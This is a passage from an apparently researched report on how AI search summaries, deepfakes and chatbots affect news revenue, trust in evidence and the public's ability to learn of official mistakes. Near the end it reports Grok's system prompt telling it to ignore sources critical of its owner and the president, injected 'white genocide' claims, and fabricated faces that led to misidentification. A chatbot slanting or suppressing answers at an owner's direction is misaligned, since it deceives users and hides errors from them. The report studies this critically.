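People did not search more often to make up for the missing visits, and clicks on advertisements stayed about the same. Those who never saw summaries were just as satisfied with their searches. Agarwal and Sen sent all of a third group's searches to Google's conversational AI Mode, and those who stayed in this group clicked on other sites even less. But many dropped out or tried to get around the extension, so that result is only suggestive. All the participants were fairly active desktop users of Chrome, who may differ from people searching on their phones.

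The effect on Wikipedia was much smaller. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compared about half a million English articles with their German and French versions, whose readers mostly lived in countries where Google had not yet made the summaries standard. After May 2024, search visits to the English articles fell by 5.45 percent relative to the German ones and 4.82 percent relative to the French, or roughly 100 million visits a month. Some researchers still cite an older estimate of about 15 percent, as in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026).

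The Wikipedia estimate understates the effect on a search that produces a summary, because it averages over many people and searches that got no summary. Only about 40 percent of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, and Google showed summaries for a minority of searches in 2024. Wikipedia also ranks near the top of many results and often appears in the summaries, which may bring it visits that a local newspaper would not get.

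Intermediaries can help publishers. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite research showing that Spanish publishers lost visitors when Google News, which lists headlines with links, shut down in Spain. They also cite a study which found that comments on the discussion site Reddit increased after AI Overviews began to draw on it. But a complete answer often removes the reason to click that a list of headlines gives readers. Reddit also offers an ongoing conversation that readers may want to join, which most news articles don't offer.

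None of these experiments and comparisons measured how the lost visits affected publishers' finances, and the evidence on that comes mostly from publishers themselves. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* reports that the music site Stereogum blamed the summaries for the loss of 70 percent of its advertising revenue, and that the travel blog The Planet D closed after its traffic fell by 90 percent. Neither site was a government watchdog, but they show how quickly a site that depends on search traffic and advertising can fail, and some local news sites depend on the same income.

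### The decline that began before AI

American newsrooms were shrinking long before people could get news from AI chatbots. The Pew Research Center estimated in 2021 that newsroom employment fell from about 114,000 in 2008 to about 85,000 in 2020, including a drop from about 71,000 to 31,000 at newspapers. Classified advertising had moved to sites such as Craigslist, and Google and Facebook had taken much of the other advertising. Any effect of AI comes on top of these losses and falls on newsrooms that already have fewer staff.

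Later losses also have several causes. Şimşek, in *Safeguarding access to reliable information in the age of AI*, a background paper for the Forum on Information and Democracy, reports that over about three years visits to publishers from Facebook fell by 43 percent and visits from X by 46 percent. These falls had little to do with AI summaries. The paper also cites a forecast by the Reuters Institute, a journalism research center at Oxford, that visits from search engines will drop by more than 40 percent within three years. Publishers who believe this forecast may cut staff before any such drop occurs.

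The timing of traffic losses helps separate their causes. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (Zhao and Berman, 2025) uses daily visits to 30 American newspaper sites to estimate when traffic shifted to a lower level. The major shifts came in early 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT and more than a year before AI Overviews. Visits from search held steady until May 2024, so the early fall came mainly from people going directly to newspaper sites less often. Both kinds of traffic declined after AI Overviews arrived. Google also changed its ranking of search results in August 2024, so not all of the later decline is due to AI.

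Business Insider shows how easily the effects of AI get mixed with other causes. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* reports that the site's search traffic fell by 55 percent between April 2022 and April 2025, and that it cut 21 percent of its staff. AI Overviews existed for only the last year of that period. The same article reports that Vox Media began selling parts of its business in May 2026 because of the "decimation of search traffic". By then, AI Overviews were two years old and much more common.

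Suppose a newspaper gets a third of its visits from search, and AI summaries appear on 42 percent of searches and cut clicks on those searches by 38 percent. If the affected searches would otherwise have brought as many visits as the others, the newspaper would lose roughly 16 percent of its search traffic and 5 percent of all its visits. This would hurt a publisher with thin profits, but it is far smaller than the losses of the previous two decades. The loss would grow if Google showed summaries more often or if readers moved to chatbots altogether, as young people are beginning to do. Şimşek reports that by December 2025, 40 percent of adults aged 18 to 24 used AI tools to look for information every week.

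Hiring data do not yet show AI replacing reporters. Zhao and Berman found that editorial and content jobs made up a growing share of publishers' job postings after the arrival of generative AI. But postings are a weak guide to employment, because a newspaper can advertise for one editor while dismissing several others. The share can also rise because publishers advertise fewer other jobs. In *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026), an interview study of engineers at news organizations, one engineer said that an internal chatbot had led to the firing of some proofreaders. Proofreaders don't do the reporting, but an investigation that may lead to a libel suit needs careful reading before publication.

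### Payment for the use of reporting

If AI companies paid for the reporting they use, publishers could recover some of the lost income. News Corp, which owns *The Wall Street Journal*, signed an agreement with OpenAI in 2024 that the *Journal* valued at more than $250 million over five years, including credits for the use of OpenAI's technology. That is roughly $50 million a year, or half of one percent of News Corp's annual revenue of about $10 billion, so such deals help but will not replace an advertising business.

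Şimşek finds that most of the money goes to large publishers with lawyers and well-known names. Small, local and independent outlets are largely left out, and Gao and colleagues found that closures did the most damage where few papers remained. A fixed sum for an archive may keep a company in business without making the next investigation any more profitable, because the company receives the same amount whether or not it investigates. In the terms of Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet's model, only a payment that grows with new reporting offsets a rise in λ.

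Publishers have little power to insist on better terms. About three-quarters of the top publishers that Zhao and Berman studied told AI companies' automated collectors to stay off their sites, mostly from the middle of 2023. Within six weeks, they had about 7 percent fewer weekly visits than publishers that had not yet done so or never did. Some of the missing visits came from machines, but a smaller sample of human browsing showed a similar, less certain fall. Zhao and Berman suspect that publishers lost exposure when chatbots stopped naming them. Some publishers later let the collectors back in.

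Copyright law gives publishers some leverage, but it protects the wording of an article, not the facts in it. If a reporter spends six months proving that an agency wrongly rejected disability claims, an AI system may legally restate that finding in different words as soon as the article is published. Publishers have a stronger case when a company copies whole articles to train a model, which is part of what *The New York Times* alleged when it sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023. Şimşek separates training from retrieval, in which a system looks up current articles to answer a question, and notes that no major jurisdiction has settled the law on either. Retrieval may matter more for news, because models are trained before the latest stories are published.

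Governments could require payment instead. Australia passed a law in 2021 that pushed Google and Facebook to negotiate with publishers, and Canada followed in 2023. Google agreed to pay Canadian publishers 100 million Canadian dollars a year, but Facebook's owner, Meta, removed news from its platforms in Canada rather than pay. An AI company could also drop news to avoid paying, leaving its users with answers drawn from whatever sources remained. Şimşek describes other options, including levies on AI companies, compulsory licenses and collective bargaining by the whole news sector, which would give small outlets a better chance of being paid. People also disagree about whether the money should go only to publishers or partly to the journalists who did the work.

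### Reporters who use AI

AI can also help reporters find mistakes they would otherwise miss. The clearest cases are investigations that involved more material than a newsroom could review on its own. Two winners of the 2024 Pulitzer Prizes disclosed using machine learning for this purpose.

The Invisible Institute, a small nonprofit newsroom in Chicago, and its partner City Bureau investigated how the city's police handled reports of missing people, especially Black women and girls. The Invisible Institute had thousands of complaint files about police officers, many of which the authorities had put in categories that hid their subject. With volunteers' help, it trained a program to recognize complaints involving missing people. Reporters then read the files the program picked out and spoke to the families.

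*The New York Times* trained a program to search satellite images of southern Gaza for craters the size of those left by 2,000-pound bombs. Reporters checked the results by hand and identified more than 200 such craters in an area where Israel had told civilians to go for safety. Checking every image by eye would have taken far longer, and the story depended on counting the craters during the war.

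In both cases people used the program for sorting and did the reporting themselves. The program could not persuade a frightened family to talk or obtain the police files, which activists and lawyers had spent years fighting to release. AI makes it easier to notice a mistake when the evidence already exists in bulk, as it would in the welfare example if a reporter had thousands of rejection letters. It helps much less with a secret that nobody has written down or that an agency refuses to hand over.

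Careless use of AI creates errors that reporters then have to correct. *Echoes of Automation* describes how *The State Press*, a student newspaper at Arizona State University, retracted stories because of generative AI and announced a zero-tolerance policy. An engineer in the interview study had tried a chatbot for finding software faults and said its mistakes wasted more time than it saved. News organizations in the same study mostly used AI for routine work such as weather summaries, newsletters and editing. The savings could pay for more investigations if spent on reporters, but if they cover falling advertising income, the number of investigators may stay the same or shrink.

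## Do fabricated images, audio and video make true evidence easier to dismiss?

Reporters' evidence of misconduct puts pressure on officials only if enough people accept it as genuine. Synthetic media (images, audio, video or text made or altered with AI) can interfere with this in two ways. People may believe a fake and blame an innocent person, or they may disbelieve genuine evidence and let a wrongdoer escape. Most concern about deepfakes, which are realistic fakes of a real person's face or voice, is about the first harm. The second matters more directly for error correction, because mistakes persist when people dismiss the proof of them. It can also occur without any fake, since a guilty person only needs people to think the evidence might be fake.

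### How fakes weaken a genuine recording

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how much a recording loses when fakes become common. Suppose that a clip appears online in which the head of a welfare agency seems to tell his staff to reject valid disability claims. Before seeing it, a citizen thought there was a 20 percent chance that he had given such an order. If he gave it, a genuine clip surfaces half the time. If he did not, a fake surfaces with probability f. The citizen cannot tell the two apart by watching, so the probability of misconduct, given the clip, is

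(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × f)

The numerator is the chance that he gave the order and a genuine clip surfaced. The denominator is that chance plus the chance that he is innocent and a fake surfaced.

Now suppose a newsroom checks the clip by tracing its source and comparing it with other records, and this check passes 95 percent of genuine clips and 10 percent of fakes.

| Chance of a fake if he is innocent (f) | Probability of misconduct, unchecked clip | Probability of misconduct, clip that passed the check |
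|---|---|---|
| 1% | 93% | 99% |
| 10% | 56% | 92% |
| 30% | 29% | 80% |

When fakes are rare, an unchecked clip is close to proof of misconduct. Once f passes 12.5 percent, misconduct is less likely than not even after the citizen sees the clip, and at 30 percent the clip barely changes the citizen's mind. The newsroom's check restores most of the loss, even though it lets a tenth of the fakes through. If it let half of them through, the probability of misconduct at f = 30 percent would rise only to 44 percent. The check also wrongly rejects one genuine clip in twenty. At f = 30 percent, a citizen who learned that a clip had failed would put the probability of misconduct at about 2 percent. If newspapers lose the staff who do this work, more clips will reach people unchecked.

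For most officials, f is probably tiny, because nobody bothers to fake a clip of them. But citizens have to guess f from what they hear about deepfakes. If f is 1 percent and they believe it is 30 percent, they will think an official is probably innocent even though the evidence against him is strong. A wrongdoer therefore gains by persuading people that fakes are common.

### Politicians who call true stories fake

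The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this gain the liar's dividend. According to an essay from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, they reasoned that as people learn how realistic deepfakes have become, false claims that genuine recordings are AI-generated become more believable. In September 2025, a reporter asked Donald Trump about a video of someone throwing a bag out of a White House window. Trump suggested that AI had produced it, although a White House official had already explained it as routine maintenance. He added that if something really bad happened, he might just have to blame AI.

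In *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested whether such claims work. They ran five online experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned of a real incident in which one of four former politicians, two from each party, made an offensive or embarrassing remark. Most participants read about it, but in two experiments some watched a video instead.

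In four of the experiments, some participants then saw no response from the politician, while others saw a false claim that the story was misleading or that the video was a deepfake. One version of the claim stressed how hard it is to know what is true nowadays, and another blamed the politician's opponents. Participants then said whether they would support, defend, vote for or donate to the politician.

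The false claims increased support for the politician when they were made against written reports. The version about uncertainty raised support by 0.17 standard deviations and the version about opponents by 0.21. In the first experiment, the share of people who opposed the politician fell from about 44 percent to between 32 and 34 percent. Even people from the other party became less hostile to the politician.

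When the evidence was on video, three of the four tests found no significant gain in support. The exception was the claim that blamed opponents, which raised support by 0.14 standard deviations in November 2022, just after that year's midterm elections. Schiff and colleagues think people see video as harder to fake and so harder to deny. They also acknowledge that the comparison with text was not quite even, because a politician who says "deepfake" is alleging that somebody fabricated a video, while a politician who disputes a written story is only denying it.

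Denials work poorly against video, but this protects only some kinds of evidence. People can film a shooting or an insulting speech, whereas most evidence of a faulty benefits system or an unsafe AI model is written, in memos, rejection letters and test logs. False denials damaged written evidence most.

It is less clear how much of the damage is due to AI. In a third experiment, Schiff and colleagues compared the claim about uncertainty with an apology and with a flat denial that did not mention misinformation. The claim gained 0.10 standard deviations more support than the apology but did not do significantly better than the flat denial. Politicians denied true stories long before deepfakes existed, so blaming fakes may add little to an old tactic. General distrust may also have made plain denials more effective than they used to be, but the experiment could not test this.

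The evidence on why the claims work is mixed too. When Schiff and colleagues asked directly whether the politician had made the remark, 44 percent of people who saw no response believed it, compared with 35 or 36 percent of those who saw a false claim. They found no such effect when they asked vaguer questions in the earlier experiments. Some participants may have supported the politician for fighting back, whatever they thought of the facts.

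These results are old for this subject. Schiff and colleagues finished collecting data in the month that OpenAI released ChatGPT, and anyone can now generate realistic video with sound from a written description. Even during the experiments, the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22 percent to 8 percent in under two years. If video persuaded people because they thought it was hard to fake, that advantage has probably shrunk. The experiments also used fairly mild scandals and politicians who were out of office, so the real effect could be larger or smaller.

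### Does distrust spread to all evidence?

A general loss of trust would do more harm than a few politicians escaping blame, because people would be readier to doubt all later evidence. Schiff and colleagues expected false claims of fakery to lower trust in the media, but found no drop compared with a politician saying nothing. However, only 23 to 33 percent of participants who saw no such claim trusted the media in the first place. Trust was 0.12 standard deviations lower after a false claim than after an apology, perhaps because an apology confirms that the reporters were right. A single survey message is also a weak test of an effect that would build up over years.

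Warnings about misinformation can also make people doubt true content more generally. *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow, 2022) tested the effect of warning people about deepfakes before showing them political videos. The warnings did not help people spot manipulated videos, and they made people more likely to call real ones fake. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Emma Hoes and colleagues, 2024) found that fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation made people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong less likely to believe false statements, but also less likely to believe true ones. In terms of the Bayes example, these efforts raised people's estimate of f without making them better at checking.

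Distrust can also send people to better sources. In a field experiment by Filipe Campante and colleagues (2025), which Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet cite, readers of the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* visited its site about 2.5 percent more in the days after learning how hard it is to recognize AI-generated photographs. But these people already read a serious newspaper, and those who follow no outlet closely may react to the same lesson by ignoring all of them.

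### AI advertisements in the 2026 midterms

In the American midterm elections of November 2026, a mass audience saw fabricated footage of politicians. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, estimates that campaigns and outside groups spent at least $187 million on ads made or altered with AI. It had found less than $50,000 of such spending in the 2024 election cycle, according to International Business Times UK's *$137M AI Ad Deluge Hits US Midterms* (2026). Lower costs explain part of the growth. A campaign ad maker cited in the same article said that a scene that once cost $2 million to film now costs about $200,000 to generate.

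Total ad spending for the cycle had passed $7 billion by late October, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026). If that total covers the same kinds of advertising as the total for AI ads, AI ads accounted for less than 3 percent of it.

More than 90 percent of the spending on AI-generated ads supported Republicans, many of whom lost, according to *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, an NPR story published by NHPR. One Democratic strategist thought the ads failed because they were often absurd. In a typical ad, four left-wing politicians in Greek armor hide inside a Trojan horse to take over Michigan.

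The headline's verdict is based on what analysts and strategists told NPR, and the story cites no measurement of how the ads affected voters. A candidate who lost might have lost by more without the ad, so losing doesn't show that the ad failed. Because over nine-tenths of the money was on one side, comparing candidates who used AI with those who didn't would mostly mean comparing Republicans with Democrats.

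The count may favor the view that AI ads are silly and harmless. Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) explains that researchers found the ads by following news reports, searching for AI disclaimers and watching for AI visuals. All three methods would miss an ad that had no disclaimer and that nobody recognized as AI. The total is therefore a minimum, and the most convincing ads are the most likely to be missing.

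Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck (2020) tested 49 ordinary campaign ads in 59 randomized experiments and found that seeing an ad changed vote choice by less than one percentage point on average. AI ads would need to work much better than that to decide many elections. However, fabricated footage can be as persuasive as real footage, according to a Utah Valley University study reported in KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media*. New York University's Center on Technology Policy suggested that AI ads are probably better at mobilizing supporters or raising money than at changing votes, according to UA.News' *US identifies 220 political ads created partly with AI*.

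For error correction, the ads' effect on trust in video may matter more than their effect on votes. The clearest case is a Republican ad against James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, that showed him reading aloud social media posts he had written years earlier. PolitiFact, a fact-checking site, explained that the posts were real but he had never filmed the readings. Voters had a legitimate interest in the posts, but by putting them in a fabricated video, his opponents gave anyone who disliked the message a reason to dismiss the posts as fake too.

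Talarico, who won, began ending his own ads with the line "Made by humans, not A.I." According to NHPR, about 61 percent of Americans were concerned that misleading deepfakes had affected the election. People with this concern may be quicker to believe a politician who calls a genuine recording fake.

### The Minneapolis shootings

Both harms appeared in Minneapolis in January 2026, when federal immigration officers shot and killed two people in less than three weeks. On January 7 an officer killed Renee Good in her car. He was masked, so people asked Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, to show his face, and Grok generated a fictitious one. People then attached a name to it that belonged to at least two men who had nothing to do with the shooting, including the publisher of the *Minnesota Star Tribune*. Viewers who trusted the image blamed the wrong people when they tried to hold somebody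 responsible.

On January 24 officers killed Alex Pretti, an intensive care nurse. Federal officials said at first that he had meant to attack them, but bystanders' videos showed him holding a phone. Someone then used AI to sharpen a blurry frame from one of these videos. The program filled in details the camera had not recorded and left one of the officers without a head. News media shared the image, and Senator Dick Durbin displayed it on the Senate floor. His office later said staff had not realized it had been altered. Other people dismissed a genuine video of an earlier scuffle between Pretti and federal agents as AI-generated.

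The altered frame showed a real event with false details. That helps anyone who wants to discredit the real footage, because they can truthfully say that a senator relied on an image altered by AI.

Even so, the fakes did not prevent a response. Within days, the government replaced the commander in charge of the operation, and the Justice Department opened a civil rights investigation into Pretti's death. Several people had filmed the shooting from different angles, and news organizations compared the recordings frame by frame, so viewers did not have to trust any single clip. A mistake inside an agency or an AI laboratory rarely has several witnesses with cameras. The evidence may be one leaked file, which the organization is likely to call a fake.

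### Detection and provenance records

Most people cannot reliably tell by looking or listening whether a file is fabricated. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel et al., 2024) combined the results of 56 papers and found that people judged correctly about 55 percent of the time, not reliably better than guessing.

Detection software does better, but mainly on fakes like those it was trained on. In *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Nuria Chandra and colleagues (2025) tested freely available detectors on fakes that had circulated on social media in 2024. On a standard measure of accuracy, the detectors scored 45 to 50 percent lower than on older test sets. Commercial detectors were more accurate, but not as accurate as human forensic analysts. These errors matter because, in the Bayes example, a clip that passes a poor check is still weak evidence.

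Some AI companies put invisible marks in what their systems generate, which makes it easier to detect. When Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, posted an image of what appeared to be a female version of Talarico, Google's chatbot Gemini identified most or all of it as made by Google's AI, PolitiFact reported. Such a tool can recognize only its own company's marks, so it cannot show that an image without them is authentic. Even a perfect detector would be unhelpful for the sharpened frame from Minneapolis, because it would correctly detect AI in a picture of a real event.

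Provenance records take the opposite approach and try to prove that genuine files are genuine. A provenance record is data attached to a file that shows where it came from and how people have edited it. In the main industry standard, called Content Credentials, the process works like this:

1. The camera or editing program computes a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.
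2. It records facts such as the device, the time and any edits, and signs them together with the fingerprint, using a secret key.
3. Anyone can use a matching public key to confirm the signature and recompute the fingerprint. If the two fingerprints differ, somebody has changed the file without recording it.

The cryptography is sound, but the record of a file's origin still has to reach the viewer. In October 2025 *The Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video with Content Credentials to eight social media platforms. Only YouTube indicated to viewers that the video was not real, and only in the description, where few would look. Signing can also fail in the camera. Nikon suspended its signing service in 2025 after a photographer found a way to make one of its cameras sign an image it had not taken.

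Leaks pose a more basic difficulty, because many sources remove identifying data to protect themselves, and a record of the device and time could expose them. While few genuine clips carry a record, a missing one is only weak evidence that a clip is fake. Take the case above in which f is 30 percent, and suppose that fakes never carry a valid record. If 5 percent of genuine clips do, a clip without a record leaves the probability of misconduct at 28 percent. If 90 percent do, it lowers the probability to 4 percent. The more widely people adopt provenance records, the easier it becomes to dismiss an anonymous leak, unless a newsroom can vouch for it without naming the source.

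### Labels and disclosure laws

AI labels have had mixed results, partly because researchers tested them on different kinds of material. *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker* (2024) describes an experiment in which about 200 people watched labeled videos of President Joe Biden, some genuine and some deepfakes. They later correctly identified about 94 percent of the deepfakes but about 84 percent of the genuine videos, so some people remembered real statements as fake even after seeing them labeled as real.

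Labels do less to weaken an argument. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, gave 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies. Participants generally believed the labels, but the labels did not reduce the messages' effect on their opinions. This is reasonable, since an argument about college athletes' pay can be good whoever wrote it. But a video of a politician taking a bribe is evidence only if the camera recorded a real event.

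Labels can also reduce trust in genuine material. The foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants made two versions of an ad for an invented mayoral candidate, one with AI and one without, and showed each with and without a disclaimer. According to Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds*, the disclaimer made viewers more skeptical even of the ad made without AI. The consultants would prefer looser rules, so their study needs independent confirmation, but it fits with other research. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi (2024) found that people rated headlines with an AI label as less accurate, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or an AI had written them. A 2024 New York University experiment, described in Engadget's *Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads*, also found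 that voters reacted badly to AI disclaimers. If a label lowers trust by itself, someone could discredit a genuine recording by labeling it as AI.

A missing label can mislead too. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues (2020) found that when some false headlines carried warnings, people judged unlabeled false headlines to be more accurate, presumably because they assumed someone had checked them. In its October count, Wesleyan found a disclaimer on only 27 percent of AI ads, so a viewer who relied on labels would have taken most of the fabricated ads for ordinary ones. Some labels were also easy to miss. The Express Tribune (2026) reported that the words "AI-generated" appeared in small type in a corner of the ad against Talarico. Another ad against him showed its label for three seconds, according to UA.News' *More than $187 million spent on AI political ads in the US*.

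Many of the labels are missing because the law does not require them. No federal rule makes political advertisers disclose AI, and bills against knowingly deceptive AI videos of federal candidates have not left committee. About 30 states have laws on political deepfakes, but NHPR notes that not all of them require disclaimers, and KSL reports that more than half apply only during a set period before an election. In *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, Franz and Ridout (2026), two of the Wesleyan project's directors, blame this patchwork for the many ads that disclose nothing. Stricter laws may not survive in court. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down two California laws on election deepfakes, one on free speech grounds.

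Even a strict disclosure law would address only the first harm. It would require people who publish fakes to say so, but it wouldn't stop an official from calling a genuine recording fake. An ordinary fact-check is the remedy with direct experimental support against that lie. In one of the experiments by Schiff and colleagues, some participants read a statement rejecting the politician's false claim immediately after seeing it, and the politician's gain in support disappeared. That gain was small, at 0.08 standard deviations. Outside an experiment, the fact-check would also arrive later, and most people who had heard the lie might never see it, as the official's estimate from Rice's Aspen panel suggests.

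## What changes when people get their news from a few AI systems?

People have to see a fact-check or an investigation before it can help correct a mistake. Most people still find this reporting through newspapers, television or social media, but some now rely on AI systems. A few companies run the most popular ones. If one of these systems leaves out a scandal, millions of people may miss it at once.

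### How many people use AI for news

Few people get most of their news from AI so far. The Reuters Institute surveys people in 48 markets for its annual Digital News Report, and its *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10 percent of them used a chatbot for news every week, up from 7 percent in 2025. Weekly use was 17 percent in the youngest age group and 5 percent in the oldest. Only 1 percent of all respondents called AI their main source. Press Gazette (2026) reports that use did not rise in Britain or the United States. Far more people, 54 percent, got news from social media and video networks, according to The Online Citizen's *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (2026).

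Most of this use does not yet replace other news. The heaviest news consumers were more than twice as likely to use chatbots as people who check the news once a day. Someone who reads three newspapers and then asks a chatbot a follow-up question has gained a source, and error correction suffers only when the chatbot replaces the newspapers.

Surveys about chatbots also miss much of people's contact with AI. In a 2026 survey by the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants, reported by The Standard (2026), only 1 percent of respondents considered AI their most credible source of election information. One in five voters planned to use AI to look into a race on their ballot, but about twice as many had already received election details from an AI search summary. Many people who would never ask a chatbot about politics therefore read AI answers when they search on Google.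 Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election* (2026) found a similar share of chatbot users in a May 2026 poll of registered voters, 15 percent of whom planned to ask chatbots for political information.

Google turns off its summaries for some searches about breaking news and shows links to reporting instead. A summary is therefore more likely to appear when someone looks up the background to a story, for example by searching a month after it broke to find out who was responsible for a faulty benefits system.

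Readers could protect themselves by checking the sources, but most probably don't. According to the Reuters Institute, 4 percent of people say they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news, compared with 19 percent from a search engine. The comparison is unfair to chatbots because both figures include people who never use the service, and only about 9 percent of people in the surveyed countries used chatbots for news. Roughly four in ten of those users therefore claimed to click through regularly. They probably exaggerated, since Pew recorded people's Google searches and found that they almost never clicked on a source in an AI summary.

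### Five newspapers and one chatbot

Suppose five news outlets each have a 60 percent chance of reporting a particular government mistake, independently of one another. The chance that all five miss it is 0.4 to the fifth power, or about 1 percent. If everyone relies instead on one AI intermediary that has a 90 percent chance of reporting the mistake, there is a 10 percent chance that nobody hears about it, even though the intermediary is more reliable than any single outlet.

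The single intermediary does better in other ways. If each outlet has a fifth of the readers, and each reader follows only one outlet, the figures are:

| | Five outlets | One AI intermediary |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that nobody hears of the mistake | 1% | 10% |
| Chance that most readers hear of it | 68% | 90% |
| Average share of readers who hear of it | 60% | 90% |

The better arrangement depends on how many people must know about a mistake before it is corrected. The five outlets are much safer when one report to a court or committee is enough, but the intermediary is better when most voters need to know. A society that replaced its newspapers with a good chatbot might therefore have better-informed citizens but more mistakes that nobody notices.

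The advantage of five outlets depends on their independence, but real outlets copy one another, buy stories from the same agencies and share blind spots. If all five overlooked the mistake for the same reason in about one case in ten, they would be no safer than the intermediary. Competing chatbots could restore some independence, but less than their number suggests. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and found that on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

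An intermediary also depends on the newspapers' reporting, so it adds its own omissions to theirs. If the newspapers together uncover 99 percent of mistakes and the intermediary passes on 90 percent of those, the public hears of about 89 percent of the mistakes.

### Ordinary errors

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, ran one of the largest tests of AI assistants on news. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions that audiences had asked to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists rated 2,709 answers and found a significant problem in 45 percent of them (*News Integrity in AI Assistants*, 2025).

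The 45 percent includes answers with problems other than false claims. The most common problem was sourcing, which affected 31 percent of answers, usually because the cited page did not support the claim or the answer gave no source. Journalists found significant inaccuracy in 20 percent of answers and a serious lack of context in 14 percent. Gemini did far worse than the others on sourcing but about the same on accuracy.

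The assistants made more errors on the kinds of stories that help democracies correct their mistakes. Excluding sourcing, 9 percent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant problem, compared with 47 percent of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake. The assistants struggled with fast-moving events, complicated timelines and disputes over who had claimed what, and most political scandals involve all three. When asked about Peter Sullivan, a British man cleared of murder after more than 38 years in prison, ChatGPT implied that the police had reopened the case only after the court cleared him. They had in fact begun the new investigation while his appeal was underway, and a BBC journalist judged the answer unfair to them.

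Some quotations were false too. Of the 1,053 answers that quoted somebody directly, 12 percent had a significant problem with the quotation. Perplexity's answer about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham included a statement attributed to the city council that evaluators could not find anywhere. An official misquoted this way can fairly complain, and he can use the error to cast doubt on accurate reporting as well. The public may be receptive, since 42 percent of British adults told the BBC that they would trust the original news source less if an AI summary of it contained errors.

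The test probably makes the assistants look somewhat worse than they are. The evaluators worked for broadcasters that compete with AI companies for audiences. Each question also asked the assistant to use the evaluator's broadcaster as a source where possible, which may have led it to cite sources that fit poorly. Most importantly, nobody rated ordinary journalism by the same standard, and the assistants' raw error rate means little without that comparison. When Scott Maier (2005) asked people named in local American newspaper stories to check them, they found at least one error in 61 percent of the stories, though many of those errors were minor or matters of opinion.

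Repeat tests have had mixed results. On the BBC's own questions, the share of AI answers with a significant problem fell from 51 percent in the first round to 37 percent six months later, though inaccuracy fell only from 31 to 25 percent. *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* (Markowska, 2026) reports that a Polish research organization repeated the test in January 2026 and got similar results.

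The most recent test, described in Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, covered a wider range of civic questions. The British fact-checking charity asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many of the answers were reliable, and none repeated the main falsehoods on sensitive subjects such as asylum. But the chatbots sometimes presented old facts as current, and their answers could change from one day to the next. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* (2026) gives some examples. On September 15, DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister, weeks after Andy Burnham had replaced him. On August 4, Gemini gave 12,210 as the number of migrants who had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of the year. That figure wrongly included the arrivals on August 1, because Gemini had subtracted July's arrivals from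 the total up to August 1.

An intermittent error harms whoever sees it, but most people who ask on another day get the right answer, and anyone who compares the two will notice. An error that every copy of a system makes every day is more dangerous because users have no conflicting answer to alert them. In the EBU test, answers from ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all gave Francis as the current pope after his death, so a person who checked one against another could have become more confident in the mistake.

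Omissions are harder to notice than errors. The States United Democracy Center (2026), an American group that works on elections, examined nearly 1,000 AI answers to voters' questions in late 2025 and early 2026. The share with factual errors fell to zero, from 8.2 percent for ChatGPT and 6.9 percent for Google, but ChatGPT's lists of candidates for governor were incomplete nearly 90 percent of the time. Voters who want to replace a bad government need to know who else is running.

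Companies have also made their assistants less likely to decline a question, even though the correct answer about a breaking scandal is often that nobody knows yet. The EBU found that assistants refused only 0.5 percent of questions. It also cites tests by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. In those tests, chatbots left 31 percent of questions about false stories unanswered in August 2024 and none a year later.

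### Pressure from owners and governments

Whoever controls a chatbot can change its answers for everyone by editing its system prompt, standing instructions that users normally don't see. On May 14, 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to posts about unrelated subjects, including baseball. Elon Musk, the owner of X, had often promoted such claims. His AI company, xAI, blamed an unauthorized change to Grok's prompt by an unnamed employee. It promised to publish the prompts and to review changes more strictly. No public evidence shows that Musk ordered the change.

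An earlier episode bears more directly on error correction. In February 2025, users found that Grok's prompt included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive again blamed an employee, and the company removed the instruction. For a short time, a widely used source of information was set up to leave out criticism of its owner and the president. An owner's views may influence answers even without such an instruction. In July 2025, users noticed that a new version of Grok sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering questions on controversial subjects.

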